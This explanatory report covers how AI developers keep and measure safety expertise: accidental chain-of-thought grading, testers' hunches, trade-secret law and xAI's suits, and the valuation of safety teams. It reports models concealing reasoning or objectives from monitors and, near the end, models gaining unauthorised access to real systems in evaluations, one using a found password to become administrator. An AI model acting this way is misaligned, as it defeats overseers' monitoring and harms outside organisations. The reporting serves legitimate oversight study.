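Anthropic had made the same mistake before Google did. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, collects three cases from Anthropic's own system cards and risk reports. In the first, Claude Opus 4's reasoning was exposed to the training signal, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid this. Next, a technical error exposed the reasoning in a tiny share of Claude Opus 4.6's training episodes (an episode is one attempt at a task), mostly near the end of training. A separate error exposed the reasoning in about 8% of episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. That error had also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and nobody had noticed it for a long time.

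OpenAI had made the mistake as well, although Redwood praised it in the same post for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, which OpenAI published in May 2026, describes a system the company built to detect automatically when graders received a model's reasoning. OpenAI ran the system over past training runs and found that some graders had received the reasoning of models it had since released. The affected grader had scored 1.5% of the episodes for one of those models, GPT-5.4 Thinking.

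At least in the later cases, the developers knew the rule and still broke it. Redwood guesses, in what it calls wild speculation, that many groups at Anthropic were building training environments in parallel, that any of them could expose the reasoning by mistake, and that nobody was responsible for checking them all. Redwood also points out that Anthropic's safety case did not rely heavily on reading the reasoning, so protecting it wasn't a top priority. The mistake is hard to notice because a model that has learned to leave out its worst thoughts looks better behaved than before, which doesn't prompt anyone to investigate the way a crash would.

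None of these explanations requires much tacit skill. Redwood thinks that somebody could have caught the 8% error by inspecting 100 random samples of what the graders saw. The chance that all 100 would miss an error affecting 8% of episodes is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The earlier Opus 4.6 error affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, so 100 samples would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it. Redwood also suggests automatically changing the reasoning in an episode, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the reward changes. It estimates that a reasonably reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up.

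A checklist, a named person in charge and some software would probably have prevented most of the damage, which counts against the view that safety depends mainly on unwritten wisdom. But Redwood adds that the person reading the samples would have to know to look for exposed reasoning. Someone has to decide which of the many possible training failures deserve a check, and the Opus 4 case suggests that Anthropic's staff did not yet agree on whether this one did.

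Assessing the damage afterwards took more judgement. OpenAI reported no clear loss of monitorability (how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning), but said it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed. The reviewer said OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra worry the accident had caused.

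The remaining worry is about rare events, such as a model that mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes and gets a lower score each time. In GPT-5.4 Thinking's case, 1.5% of episodes were affected, so this would happen in about 15 episodes per million. (Redwood's review gives a figure ten times higher, which seems to be a slip.) The model might learn to stop mentioning the desire without losing it, while its overall monitorability score stayed the same. OpenAI had compared graders that saw the reasoning with graders that didn't. But two graders that don't see the reasoning can also disagree if their instructions differ slightly, and this noise could hide a small effect. Redwood put the chance that the training had suppressed something this worrying at perhaps 3%.

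Whether 15 episodes in a million could teach a model anything depends on how much training there was, which OpenAI keeps secret for commercial reasons. It also depends on how quickly different behaviours respond to training pressure, which published research doesn't settle. Redwood also warned activists and companies against focusing too much on this one kind of accident. Training new models on the outputs of older ones, or the spillover from penalties on answers, could easily matter more.

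### How much weight does a hunch deserve?

OpenAI concluded from the GPT-4o case that it should value its testers' impressions more. How much more it should value them depends on how well they distinguish bad releases from good ones.

Take an illustrative developer. Of the releases that pass its tests, 10% turn out to be bad. Its testers feel uneasy about 60% of the bad ones and 20% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 releases, they will be uneasy about 60 of the 100 bad ones and 180 of the 900 good ones, so

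P(bad | uneasy) = 60 / (60 + 180) = 25%.

If the testers are content, the chance of a bad release falls to 40 in 760, or about 5%.

A 25% chance of a bad release is a serious warning, although three out of four launches that made testers uneasy would still have gone fine. Whether to hold the release depends on the harm *L* avoided by holding back a bad release and the loss *D* from holding back a good one. Waiting is worthwhile when 0.25*L* is greater than 0.75*D*, that is, when *L* is more than three times *D*. Without the testers' opinion, *L* would have to be more than nine times *D*. Developers can keep *D* small by delaying for a few days to find out what is bothering the testers, which seems a more natural response to a vague complaint than cancelling the release.

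The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If the tests are so good that only 2% of the releases that pass them are bad, the testers' unease raises the chance that a release is bad to only about 6%. If the testers worry about half of the good releases, their unease raises that chance from 10% to just 12% in the original example. Their unease is also useful only if it reflects something that the tests don't measure, and not merely a disappointing benchmark score.

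Nobody outside OpenAI can fill in the real numbers, and the GPT-4o case is a poor guide to them. It became public because the release went wrong, and OpenAI then reviewed it and found that some testers had been uneasy. When testers worry and the launch goes well, there is no post-mortem and people forget that anyone worried. The public record therefore contains some of the correct warnings but hardly any of the false alarms. A complaint as vague as "slightly off" is also easy to count as a correct warning afterwards, because it would have fitted many other faults.

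Recording testers' unease before each launch would help, but only slowly. If a developer holds back every release that worries its testers, it may never learn which worries were justified. Bad releases are also rare. In the illustrative example, 50 releases would include about 5 bad ones, and the testers would have sensed about 3 of them. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year. At that pace, collecting 50 releases would take about ten years, and by then both the testers and the models would be different.

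## What does the law let a developer keep when a safety researcher leaves?

When a tester leaves, often for a competitor, patents, copyright, trade secret law and the employment contract determine what the developer can keep. Most of the rules below are American, and many are Californian, because OpenAI, Anthropic and several of their rivals are headquartered in California.

### Patents, copyright and trade secrets

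A patent holds even against someone who independently invents the same thing, so in principle it would be the strongest way to own a testing method. But American law requires the inventor to describe the invention fully enough for "any person skilled in the art" to make and use it, and the patent office normally publishes applications after 18 months. That makes patents useless for a private set of test questions, which loses its value once developers can train their models on it. The inventor can also assume a skilled reader, so a patent on a test for sabotage would have to explain the test, but not how an experienced evaluator comes to suspect that the test machine is misconfigured. American courts also reject patents on abstract ideas, and in *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025) a federal appeals court held that applying generic machine learning to a new kind of data isn't enough to qualify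 for a patent.

Copyright protects the way a method is expressed, but not the method itself. Section 102(b) of the US Copyright Act (17 U.S.C. 102(b)) excludes any "procedure, process, system, [or] method of operation" from protection. The Supreme Court had already held in *Baker v. Selden* (1879) that the copyright in a book explaining a bookkeeping system did not stop others from using the system. A developer normally owns the copyright in the code its employees write at work, so a departing evaluator can't take a copy. But copyright does not stop the evaluator from writing a different program at the new job that runs the same kind of test.

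Trade secret law goes further. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* think AI companies are turning to trade secret suits partly because other intellectual property law protects so little of what they do. The federal definition, in 18 U.S.C. 1839, takes in almost any business, scientific or technical information, including methods and techniques, if two conditions hold. The owner must take reasonable measures to keep the information secret. The information must also be worth something because it is secret, which means that others who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. (Working it out independently is a proper means, and so is taking a product apart to see how it works.)

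The definition doesn't require the information to be written down, so a trick for eliciting a model's abilities could qualify even if the team has only passed it on by word of mouth. The statute calls the holder of a trade secret its "owner", and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, which the government may have to pay for if it takes them. So the encyclopedia entry is wrong that nobody can own know-how, at least where someone can identify it and keep it secret. In those cases the entry is also wrong that nobody can extinguish know-how, since a company can end a trade secret at any time by publishing it.

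Workers may lawfully use the general skill and knowledge they gain on the job for their next employer. Courts do not let an employer claim this knowledge, even when the employer paid for the training. No formula separates it from a trade secret. American courts ask, among other things, whether the information is particular to one company, whether other people in the trade know it, and whether the worker already knew it on arrival. English judges reached a similar position in *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler* (1986). Fowler, a sales manager who had built up a business selling fresh chickens from refrigerated vans, left and started a competing one, using what he knew about the customers, routes and prices. The Court of Appeal allowed it. The judges held that once a job has ended, the implied duty of confidence protects only trade secrets and information confidential to a similar degree.

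Court procedure makes skill even harder to claim. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by the Boston law firm Beck Reed Riden, reports that a growing number of courts require a company suing over a trade secret to identify it with "sufficient particularity". A developer can't do this for the tacit part of its evaluators' skill, because nobody has put it into words.

### Inevitable disclosure

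Some courts have protected secrets a former employee remembers by barring the employee from a new job. The leading case is *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995). William Redmond ran PepsiCo's business unit for California and knew the company's plans for the coming year, including its prices and how it would compete in sports drinks. In late 1994 he accepted a job at Quaker, which made Gatorade. He had signed a confidentiality agreement but no non-compete clause, and PepsiCo's case did not depend on his having taken documents.

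The federal appeals court in Chicago still upheld an order that kept Redmond out of the new job until the following May. It reasoned that unless Redmond had an "uncanny ability to compartmentalize information", he would inevitably rely on PepsiCo's plans when making decisions about Gatorade. He had also not been fully candid with PepsiCo about the move, which counted against him.

Under the inevitable disclosure doctrine, a court can stop a former employee from taking a job that would inevitably lead them to use their old employer's trade secrets. Many American jurisdictions accept some version of the doctrine, but California rejects it entirely, as Tishler explains in *XAI V. OpenAI* (2026). In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), a lock manufacturer tried to stop its former vice-president of sales from working for a rival. A California appeals court refused because the doctrine would in effect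 add a non-compete clause to an ordinary employment agreement.

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 is closer to the Californian position than to *PepsiCo*. Under the act, a judge can't simply bar somebody from taking a job. The judge can attach conditions to the job, but they must be based on evidence of threatened misappropriation and "not merely on the information the person knows".

Both positions are consistent with the same view of how knowledge works. An evaluator who knows where one company's model broke will probably look there first at the next company, perhaps without noticing. The Chicago court treated people's inability to set such knowledge aside as a reason to keep Redmond away from the work. In California the same inability counts against the employer, because the only remedy that would work is to stop a person from doing their job.

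### Non-compete clauses

In California, a developer can't get by contract what PepsiCo got from a court. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code makes non-compete clauses in employment void "no matter how narrowly tailored", with a few exceptions such as the sale of a business. Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*, describe a newer ban on "stay-or-pay" clauses, which make workers pay their employer if they leave. It applies, with exceptions, to contracts signed since 1 January 2026. Nathan and colleagues think trade secret suits may increase because companies have lost another way to keep staff, but they say it's too early to tell how much.

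The United States has no general federal ban on noncompete clauses. The Federal Trade Commission adopted one in April 2024, but a federal judge in Texas struck it down that August, before it took effect, and the agency abandoned its appeal in September 2025. Since then it has acted against individual employers. Otherwise, enforceability depends on state law, and most states enforce clauses that their courts consider reasonable.

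British courts enforce a non-compete clause if it protects a legitimate interest, such as trade secrets, and goes no further than is reasonably necessary. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, had six-month non-competes for some of its British staff and year-long ones for some senior researchers, whom it went on paying during that time. The company replied that it used such clauses selectively. In November 2025 the British government asked for views on possible reforms, from a legal limit on the length of these clauses to an outright ban.

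Over a year of leave, models' time horizons would grow about tenfold at the pace METR measured, and much of what the researcher knew about particular models would go out of date. That is presumably the purpose of the clause. It may also persuade some researchers not to resign. But once a researcher has resigned, the clause keeps their skill from everyone else without preserving it for the first developer, whose remaining staff lose the researcher's help on the day the leave begins.

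### xAI's two lawsuits

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, has brought two cases that tested many of these rules. Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, heard both. Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026) gives the background: in the summer of 2025 eight engineers and executives left xAI in quick succession, nearly all of them for OpenAI.

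xAI first sued one of its own former engineers, Xuechen Li, on 28 August 2025. It accused Li of copying its entire code base before leaving for OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says*, xAI also alleged that Li had confessed in meetings and in a handwritten note, and had changed the password to an important account a week before authorising a search of it. Li denies wrongdoing. The contract Li had signed covered more than trade secrets. PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT beating technology* quotes a definition of confidential information that also included "ideas" and "processes".

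On 2 September, Lin signed the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025). It required Li to hand over devices, accounts and passwords. It also barred Li from any generative AI role at OpenAI or another competitor until xAI confirmed that all its confidential information in Li's possession had been deleted. OpenAI withdrew its job offer. The work ban resembles a non-compete, but the condition for lifting it makes sense only for files, since xAI could check that a cloud account was empty but not that Li had forgotten how it trained Grok.

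A criminal investigation then slowed the case against Li. According to Beck Reed Riden, citing Li's filings, the FBI searched Li's home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued. Li has since refused to answer some of xAI's questions, citing the constitutional right against self-incrimination. xAI was still pursuing the case in June 2026 (Stempel, 2026, *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

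xAI brought its second case on 24 September 2025, against OpenAI alone. It alleged a "strategic campaign" to hire people who knew its source code and how it built data centres, and to get them to break their promises of confidentiality, as Courthouse News Service reported at the time. OpenAI denied it. xAI's employees were leaving "in droves", its lawyers wrote in a filing quoted in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Asks Court to Dismiss Trade-Secret Suit From xAI* (2025), and had "every right to go where they choose".

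Lin dismissed the complaint on 24 February 2026 but gave xAI three weeks to amend it. Lin wrote that "[n]otably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself" (quoted in Daily Journal, *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend*, 2026). Two of the engineers, Li and Jimmy Fraiture, had allegedly copied source code to personal accounts or devices, and both had talked to the same OpenAI recruiter on an encrypted messaging app. But xAI alleged no facts suggesting that OpenAI had asked for the code or that anyone there had used it. The allegations about the other six were weaker. One had tried unsuccessfully to open an internal xAI document after starting at OpenAI.

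The February ruling rested on the principle that merely possessing a trade secret is not misappropriation. In a passage that Nathan and colleagues quote, Lin reasoned that a company would otherwise risk a lawsuit whenever it unknowingly hired someone who had taken files from their last employer. Tishler points out that the restraining order xAI won early on against Li hurt its case against OpenAI. The order kept Li from ever starting at OpenAI, so xAI couldn't argue that OpenAI had used Li's files.

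xAI asked for a six-month pause to look for more evidence. Lin refused, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026), because xAI should have investigated before it sued. The new complaint, filed in March, concentrated on a presentation that Li had given to OpenAI engineers as a job candidate.

On 15 June 2026 Lin dismissed that version too, this time without leave to amend. In her *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California), she reasoned that employers routinely ask candidates to discuss past work, and that asking Li to do so did not by itself show that OpenAI had induced Li to reveal anything secret. Otherwise, she wrote, employers could face liability "any time they inquire about a candidate’s past work".

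According to xAI, Li's slides covered the kind of know-how this report is about: which training recipes had given the best results, where problems in post-training (the later stage of training, which shapes a model's behaviour) came from, and what had gone wrong in xAI's own runs. But xAI did not file the slides with the court or allege that Li had shown them on a screen, so Lin could not tell how much detail the OpenAI engineers had heard.

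xAI argued that the label "confidential material" on the first slide should have warned the engineers. Lin found that this argument needed three inferences: that Li showed the label or read it out, that the engineers took it to refer to xAI's information rather than to Li's own promise to OpenAI to keep the recruitment private, and that they realised the information was a trade secret and not "merely sensitive". Each inference had an obvious innocent alternative, and xAI had alleged nothing to rule out those alternatives. Lin contrasted an earlier case in which a company had received a technical report with its rival's name and the word "confidential" on the cover, along with an instruction not to show it to others.

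Lin added that the claim would have failed even if OpenAI's engineers had known. Under federal law, a company misappropriates a secret only if it acquires, discloses or uses it. Lin read "acquire" to mean actively obtaining the secret, but xAI had alleged only that OpenAI's engineers sat and listened.

A single trial judge, Lin, made this ruling on the complaint, and other judges need not follow it. Lin did not decide whether the slides contained trade secrets or whether Li had revealed any. A developer that asked a candidate to bring a rival's private test questions would be in a very different legal position. Still, the ruling leaves safety researchers a lot of room to explain in interviews, in general terms, what went wrong at their last job and what helped.

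### Proving that a rival used the know-how

A company that gets past this stage still has to prove that its rival used the know-how. In *WeRide v. Huang* (2019), a case about self-driving cars, the company suing persuaded a judge with evidence about timing. Its rival had shown advanced driving abilities ten weeks after hiring away a key employee, and an expert testified that nobody could have developed them independently in that time. Beck Reed Riden doubts that this will work as well for AI models, because every developer keeps releasing new abilities and outsiders can't see what produced them. The use of safety know-how would be even harder to detect. If a new hire suddenly improved a developer's evaluations, the only public sign might be a system card that reports slightly more worrying results.

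Apple's July 2026 suit against OpenAI concerns hardware, not AI safety, but it is a useful contrast with xAI's suits. According to Law360's *Apple Alleges OpenAI, Ex-Employees Took Trade Secrets*, Apple sued OpenAI, its acquired hardware start-up io Products and two former Apple employees together, alleging a coordinated scheme to use Apple's confidential information to speed up OpenAI's move into consumer devices. xAI had sued the employee and the new employer separately, so each case was missing a defendant it needed. Apple may also find it easier to prove that its information was used, if it was. Engineers can take apart a device once it is on sale and compare it with Apple's designs, but they can't examine a testing team's judgement that way.

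### What a departing evaluation lead can take

Suppose an evaluation lead at a Californian developer resigns to join a rival. They still have copies of the test code, a private set of questions, and an internal memo on how capable a model must be before it needs stronger safeguards. They also remember which testing methods failed, and have a sense of when a model is underperforming.

| What the lead has | Main protection | What the developer can get from a court |
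|---|---|---|
| Test code | Copyright, trade secret law, contract | Return and deletion |
| Private question set | Trade secret law, copyright in the wording, contract | Return and deletion, and a ban on using remembered questions |
| Threshold memo | Contract, and perhaps trade secret law | Return of the document, and probably a ban on passing on its contents |
| Memory of failed methods | Trade secret law, if the memory is specific enough | Possibly a ban on using it, which would be hard to enforce |
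| Sense for underperformance | None | Nothing |

The lead has no right to keep the code or the questions, and taking such files can be a crime. A jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential AI technology. Prosecutors identified seven categories of trade secrets, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. But the developer can't claim the parts of its code that come from public software such as Inspect. The lead may also write new questions for the rival, using a general understanding of what makes a question hard to game.

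The developer owns the memo, and the lead has almost certainly promised to keep its contents confidential. But those contents are a trade secret only if they are valuable to the developer because rivals don't know them. A memo showing that the next model is close to a threshold might qualify, since it could help a competitor predict when the model will be released. A memo recording an awkward compromise over where to set the threshold may be embarrassing but not valuable in this sense, in which case it would count as "merely sensitive" under Lin's distinction.

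Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, the lead also can't be held liable for giving a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This exception may not help if the memo is alarming but describes nothing illegal, and it doesn't cover giving the memo to the new employer.

Lawyers call knowledge of what failed "negative know-how". According to the official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most American state trade secret laws, the results of long and expensive research proving that a process does not work could be a trade secret. This applies even if the lead took no notes. In *Ed Nowogroski Insurance v. Rucker* (1999), the Supreme Court of Washington State held that a memorised client list gets the same protection as a written one. So the developer could well own the finding that a particular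 kind of extra training, tried for four months on a particular model, did not improve its hacking scores.

It's hard to see how the lead could respect that right, though. If a colleague at the new job proposes the same kind of extra training, the lead will know it would waste four months. Saying so arguably uses the secret, but keeping quiet lets a safety team do useless work, and the lead's expression may give the answer away anyway. The lead's legal position is stronger when the lesson is more general. "Extra training rarely helps on tasks like these," for example, sounds like experience any evaluator might have picked up.

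The lead's sense for when a model is underperforming is general skill, even though the lead acquired it on the developer's payroll, from the developer's models, at considerable expense. A broad contract probably won't let the developer keep that skill, at least in California. In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), a California appeals court refused to enforce confidentiality terms so broad that they would have kept a securities trader from working in the field at all.

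The developer may still have a claim to parts of that sense. If the lead can say that one unreleased model tends to stop after a failed login, and that a certain prompt makes it continue, that information is about the developer's product and could be a trade secret. The developer would have a much stronger claim if the lead had written it down before resigning.

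## Can safety expertise be valued or counted?

A developer can't go to court to keep an evaluation lead's sense of when a model is underperforming, and its accountants can't list that sense as an asset, for much the same reason. The accountants can still put a price on the team, and outsiders can count its members and papers, but it is much harder to find a figure that would fall if the team got worse at its work.

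### Staff skill in company accounts

In much of the world outside the United States, companies follow IAS 38, the international accounting standard on intangible assets. Under IAS 38, a company must control something before it can list it as an asset on its balance sheet, meaning it can collect the future benefits and keep others from them. A company usually has "insufficient control" over the benefits of a skilled team, because the staff can resign.

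Legal rights can affect whether expertise counts as an asset. A football club that buys a player lists the transfer fee as an asset because the fee bought the player's registration, and no other club can field the player without it. A player from the club's own youth team may be just as good but be listed at almost nothing. Technical knowledge can also pass the control test if copyright or a duty of confidentiality protects it. A developer's private question set is therefore more likely to qualify as an asset than its evaluators' judgement, though it would have to meet further conditions.

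Hunter (2002), in *Intellectual Capital*, sorts intangibles by how fully a company can own and sell them. A company can do both with some, such as patents. It can own others, including business secrets and unfinished research, but can't easily separate them out and sell them. Human capital, the skills and knowledge of the staff, is among the intangibles whose ownership is incomplete or disputed. Following earlier work by Blair and Wallman, Hunter says human capital fails the accounting tests of discreteness, observability and control.

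Control is a matter of ownership, so a lack of control supports the encyclopedia's first claim but does little to support its fourth, that know-how can't be quantified. A company knows exactly how much it spent on training its evaluators, but it has to record the money as an expense of that year, like electricity.

A purchase brings the team closer to the books. Suppose a developer pays $650 million for a safety-testing start-up whose computers, software, patents and cash, less its debts, are worth $150 million. The buyer records the rest as goodwill, the part of a price that it can't attach to anything identifiable:

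goodwill = $650m − $150m = $500m.

That $500 million includes the value of the team, along with the start-up's reputation, its future customers and whatever the buyer hopes to gain by combining the businesses. Even if the buyer wanted only the team, it can't list the team as a separate asset, because IFRS 3, the international standard on business purchases, counts an assembled workforce (a trained staff already in place) as part of goodwill. American rules do the same. The reasoning is that no contract covers the workforce as a whole and nobody could sell it without disrupting the business.

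If the whole team resigned the next morning, the $500 million of goodwill could stay on the buyer's books. Companies test goodwill for lost value at least once a year, but they test it for a whole unit of the business. Suppose the buyer has put the start-up into a division that has a book value of $3 billion and would sell for $5 billion. The buyer would write down goodwill only if losing the team reduced the division's value by more than $2 billion.

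US accounting rules can treat the same 20 employees differently depending on what else a company acquires with them. If the purchase amounts to a business, the value of the workforce is included in goodwill. If it is only a group of assets, the company records no goodwill and can list the workforce as a separate asset.

In a 2024 survey by the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, 86% of respondents thought that financial statements were becoming less suited to businesses rich in intangibles. Prall (2025), writing for the International Valuation Standards Council in *Reforming Intangible Reporting*, cites the survey in arguing for gradual reform, starting with companies breaking down what they spend on creating and maintaining intangibles. The International Accounting Standards Board began a comprehensive review of IAS 38, its standard on intangible assets, in April 2024,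 and the review was still at the research stage in 2025.

Better disclosure of spending would help a little, for example by showing that a developer had halved its evaluation budget. But reform seems unlikely to put staff skill itself on the balance sheet, because disclosing more would not give a company control over whether people stay.

### What it would cost to replace a team

Valuers regularly put a price on workforces, often because they need it to value something else. To value a set of customer contracts, for example, they estimate the income from the contracts and subtract a fair charge for everything else that helps to earn it, including the staff. They usually price the staff at replacement cost, which is what the company would spend to hire and train an equivalent team.

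Here is an illustrative calculation for one evaluator who costs $600,000 a year:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Recruiter's fee, at 25% of a year's pay | $150,000 |
| Training | $50,000 |
| Six months at half the normal output | $150,000 |
| **Total** | **$350,000** |

For a team of 20 this comes to $7 million, or 1.4% of the goodwill in the example above.

A team that misses dangerous abilities costs as much to replace as a team that finds them, if their pay and training are alike. Replacement cost can even fall because a team does good work. If the team writes an excellent manual that lets newcomers reach full output in three months, the cost per person falls to $275,000 and the team's estimated value falls by $1.5 million, to $5.5 million. Valuing a team at replacement cost also assumes that an equivalent team is available to hire.

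Accounting standard-setters knew about this weakness. IFRS 3 defines an assembled workforce to exclude the specialised knowledge and experience that employees bring to their jobs. America's Financial Accounting Standards Board reasoned in 2001 that replacement cost did not faithfully measure a workforce's intellectual capital. The $7 million therefore reflects the value of having 20 employees already in place and excludes their expertise.

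Valuers could instead estimate the losses the team prevents. If the team lowers the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident from 2% to 1%, it saves an expected $100 million a year, but only half that if it lowers the chance to 1.5%. Nobody can tell a 1% chance from a 1.5% chance by watching one company for a few years, and the size of the accident is no easier to estimate. Anthropic warned in its 2026 share prospectus that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Much of the harm would also fall on people outside the company, so a valuation based on the company's own income would miss it.

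### Amazon's culture of innovation

Tax authorities have tried hardest to value a company's way of working, because companies can move profits abroad by moving intangibles. *Amazon v. Commissioner*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2019, concerned a reorganisation in 2005 and 2006. Amazon gave a Luxembourg subsidiary the use of the intangibles behind its European business, and the subsidiary had to pay for those that already existed. Amazon put the payment at about $255 million, while the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) put it at about $3.6 billion.

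The IRS had valued the European business as a going concern. Its figure took in Amazon's workforce in place, its goodwill and its "culture of innovation". Amazon replied that the tax regulations covered only assets that a company could transfer independently of the business. The court found the wording ambiguous but agreed with Amazon, largely because of how officials had drafted the regulations in the 1990s. (The gap of more than $3 billion is not a price for the culture, since the two sides also disagreed about such things as how long Amazon's technology would stay useful.)

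By then, Congress had changed the law for later transfers. The statutory list of intangible property already included know-how, and the December 2017 tax reform added goodwill, going concern value and workforce in place. It also removed a condition that an intangible must have substantial value independent of any individual's services. The judges remarked that the IRS would plainly have won under the new law.

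For tax purposes, the United States now treats a trained workforce as property that a company can transfer, which makes the encyclopedia's account questionable as a statement of law. Congress made companies pay tax on the workforce's value when a business moves, but it did not make anyone's skill easier to hand over. The 2017 reform also told the IRS to value intangibles together where that gives the most reliable result, so the agency can tax the whole bundle without valuing the skill separately.

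Buyers also have little tax reason to separate the value of a workforce from goodwill. Since 1993 they have been able to deduct the cost of a purchased workforce from their taxable income over 15 years, the same period as for goodwill. If the deal above counted as a purchase of assets, the buyer would deduct about $33 million a year for the $500 million, regardless of how much of it paid for the team.

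### What outsiders can count

Headcount is the simplest public measure, but developers seldom publish one for their safety staff. Anthropic had 5,000 employees across all roles in August 2026, according to a PitchBook figure reported by Euronews (2026). The company was also advertising more than 500 jobs, including about 90 in sales, over 60 in AI research and engineering and 47 in security, according to Fortune (2026). Some of the research jobs presumably involved safety, but the categories don't show how many.

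In a 2024 post, Google DeepMind researchers wrote that their AGI safety and alignment group had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) The group had therefore nearly doubled, but the post did not give its size. One of the few actual counts came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, who told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of OpenAI staff working on the long-term risks of AGI had fallen from about 30 to about 16.

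Any count of safety experts depends on who qualifies. Hunter objects to statistics that count every employee in a "knowledge-based" industry as a knowledge worker and nobody elsewhere as one. Counting the people on teams with "safety" in their name has the same fault. It would miss, for example, an infrastructure engineer who notices that a grader has access to the model's reasoning.

Ratios based on headcount can be misleading measures of safety expertise because they can rise when a company loses it. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that Anthropic earned $6.6 million per employee, close to the chipmaker Nvidia's $7.2 million. The figure divides 12 months' revenue by the most recently reported annual headcount. If a company with 5,000 staff and that ratio dismissed a safety team of 200, the ratio would rise to about $6.9 million, at least until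 a safety failure reduced revenue.

Retention rates measure whether people stay. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers from public profiles, estimated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's hires were still there after two years, against 78% at Google DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. These rates cover whole companies, so a safety team could lose its most experienced members while the company's rate rose. A team can also have high retention because other companies aren't trying to hire its members.

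Publication counts come closer to measuring safety work. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The count suits their purpose, which was to see which approaches the companies were pursuing. As a measure of expertise, however, it leaves out unpublished work and favours people who write papers over people who spend their time reading transcripts.

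The best-known graded index comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. A panel of outside experts grades each company using evidence the institute gathers, including published documents and a questionnaire. The December 2025 edition used 35 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and five other companies got grades in the D range. None scored above a D for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of AI more capable than people.

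The index is more informative than any headcount because its expert panel can distinguish a serious safety framework from an empty one. But its grades reflect what companies do and disclose, so a company can raise its grade by publishing a document. In an earlier edition, OpenAI got credit for being the only company to publish its full whistleblowing policy. Publishing the policy justifies a higher governance grade, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI's testers can tell a broken test from a harmless model.

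### What Anthropic tells its investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must describe its staff and risks in a registration statement. Since 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has asked for the number of employees and any measures of human capital that management uses to run the business, where these are material. The SEC lets companies choose the measures.

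In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, Anthropic is unusually frank about danger. The risk factors run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to Mills's *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026). Several concern safety expertise. Anthropic warns that its models' capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. The models increasingly do Anthropic's safety research, and Nolan quotes a further warning that the company's ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline" because they have become better at concealing their objectives.

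An investor who took these warnings seriously would want to know how well Anthropic can measure alignment now and whether it was better at this a year ago, but the warnings include no figure for that. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, notes that the filing mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the erosion of people's skills, though Anthropic does acknowledge that human oversight can fail under pressure to be productive. Chakravorti wants a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", that would name who checks the AI and say whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it. A company could report these facts without revealing any secrets.

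The filing does treat some individuals as important. Nolan lists the reputation of Dario Amodei, the chief executive, among the filing's notable risks, and one section of Mowshowitz's (2026) close reading, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, is headed "Anthropic Is Nothing Without Its People". Technology companies routinely warn investors that key staff may leave and that rivals may obtain know-how that patents don't protect. Lawyers word such warnings broadly, partly to protect the company from shareholders' lawsuits, so investors can't learn from them which departures would harm the company.

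Anthropic specifies voting power far more exactly than safety expertise. A special share will give a company formed by its seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. Mowshowitz reads the arrangements as passing control to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, once enough founders have left. Lawyers can arrange that transfer years ahead because votes are legal rights, but they have no comparable way to transfer a founder's judgement about when to stop a training run.

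Counts of disclosed accidents are hard to interpret, even though they seem a more direct measure of safety expertise. Mills reports that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations, and that in one case a model used a password it had found to become an administrator. Investors may reasonably worry about how Anthropic contained its tests. But a team has to notice an incident before it can disclose it, so a developer with poor evaluators might report none. A rising count could mean worse containment, better detection or more tests.

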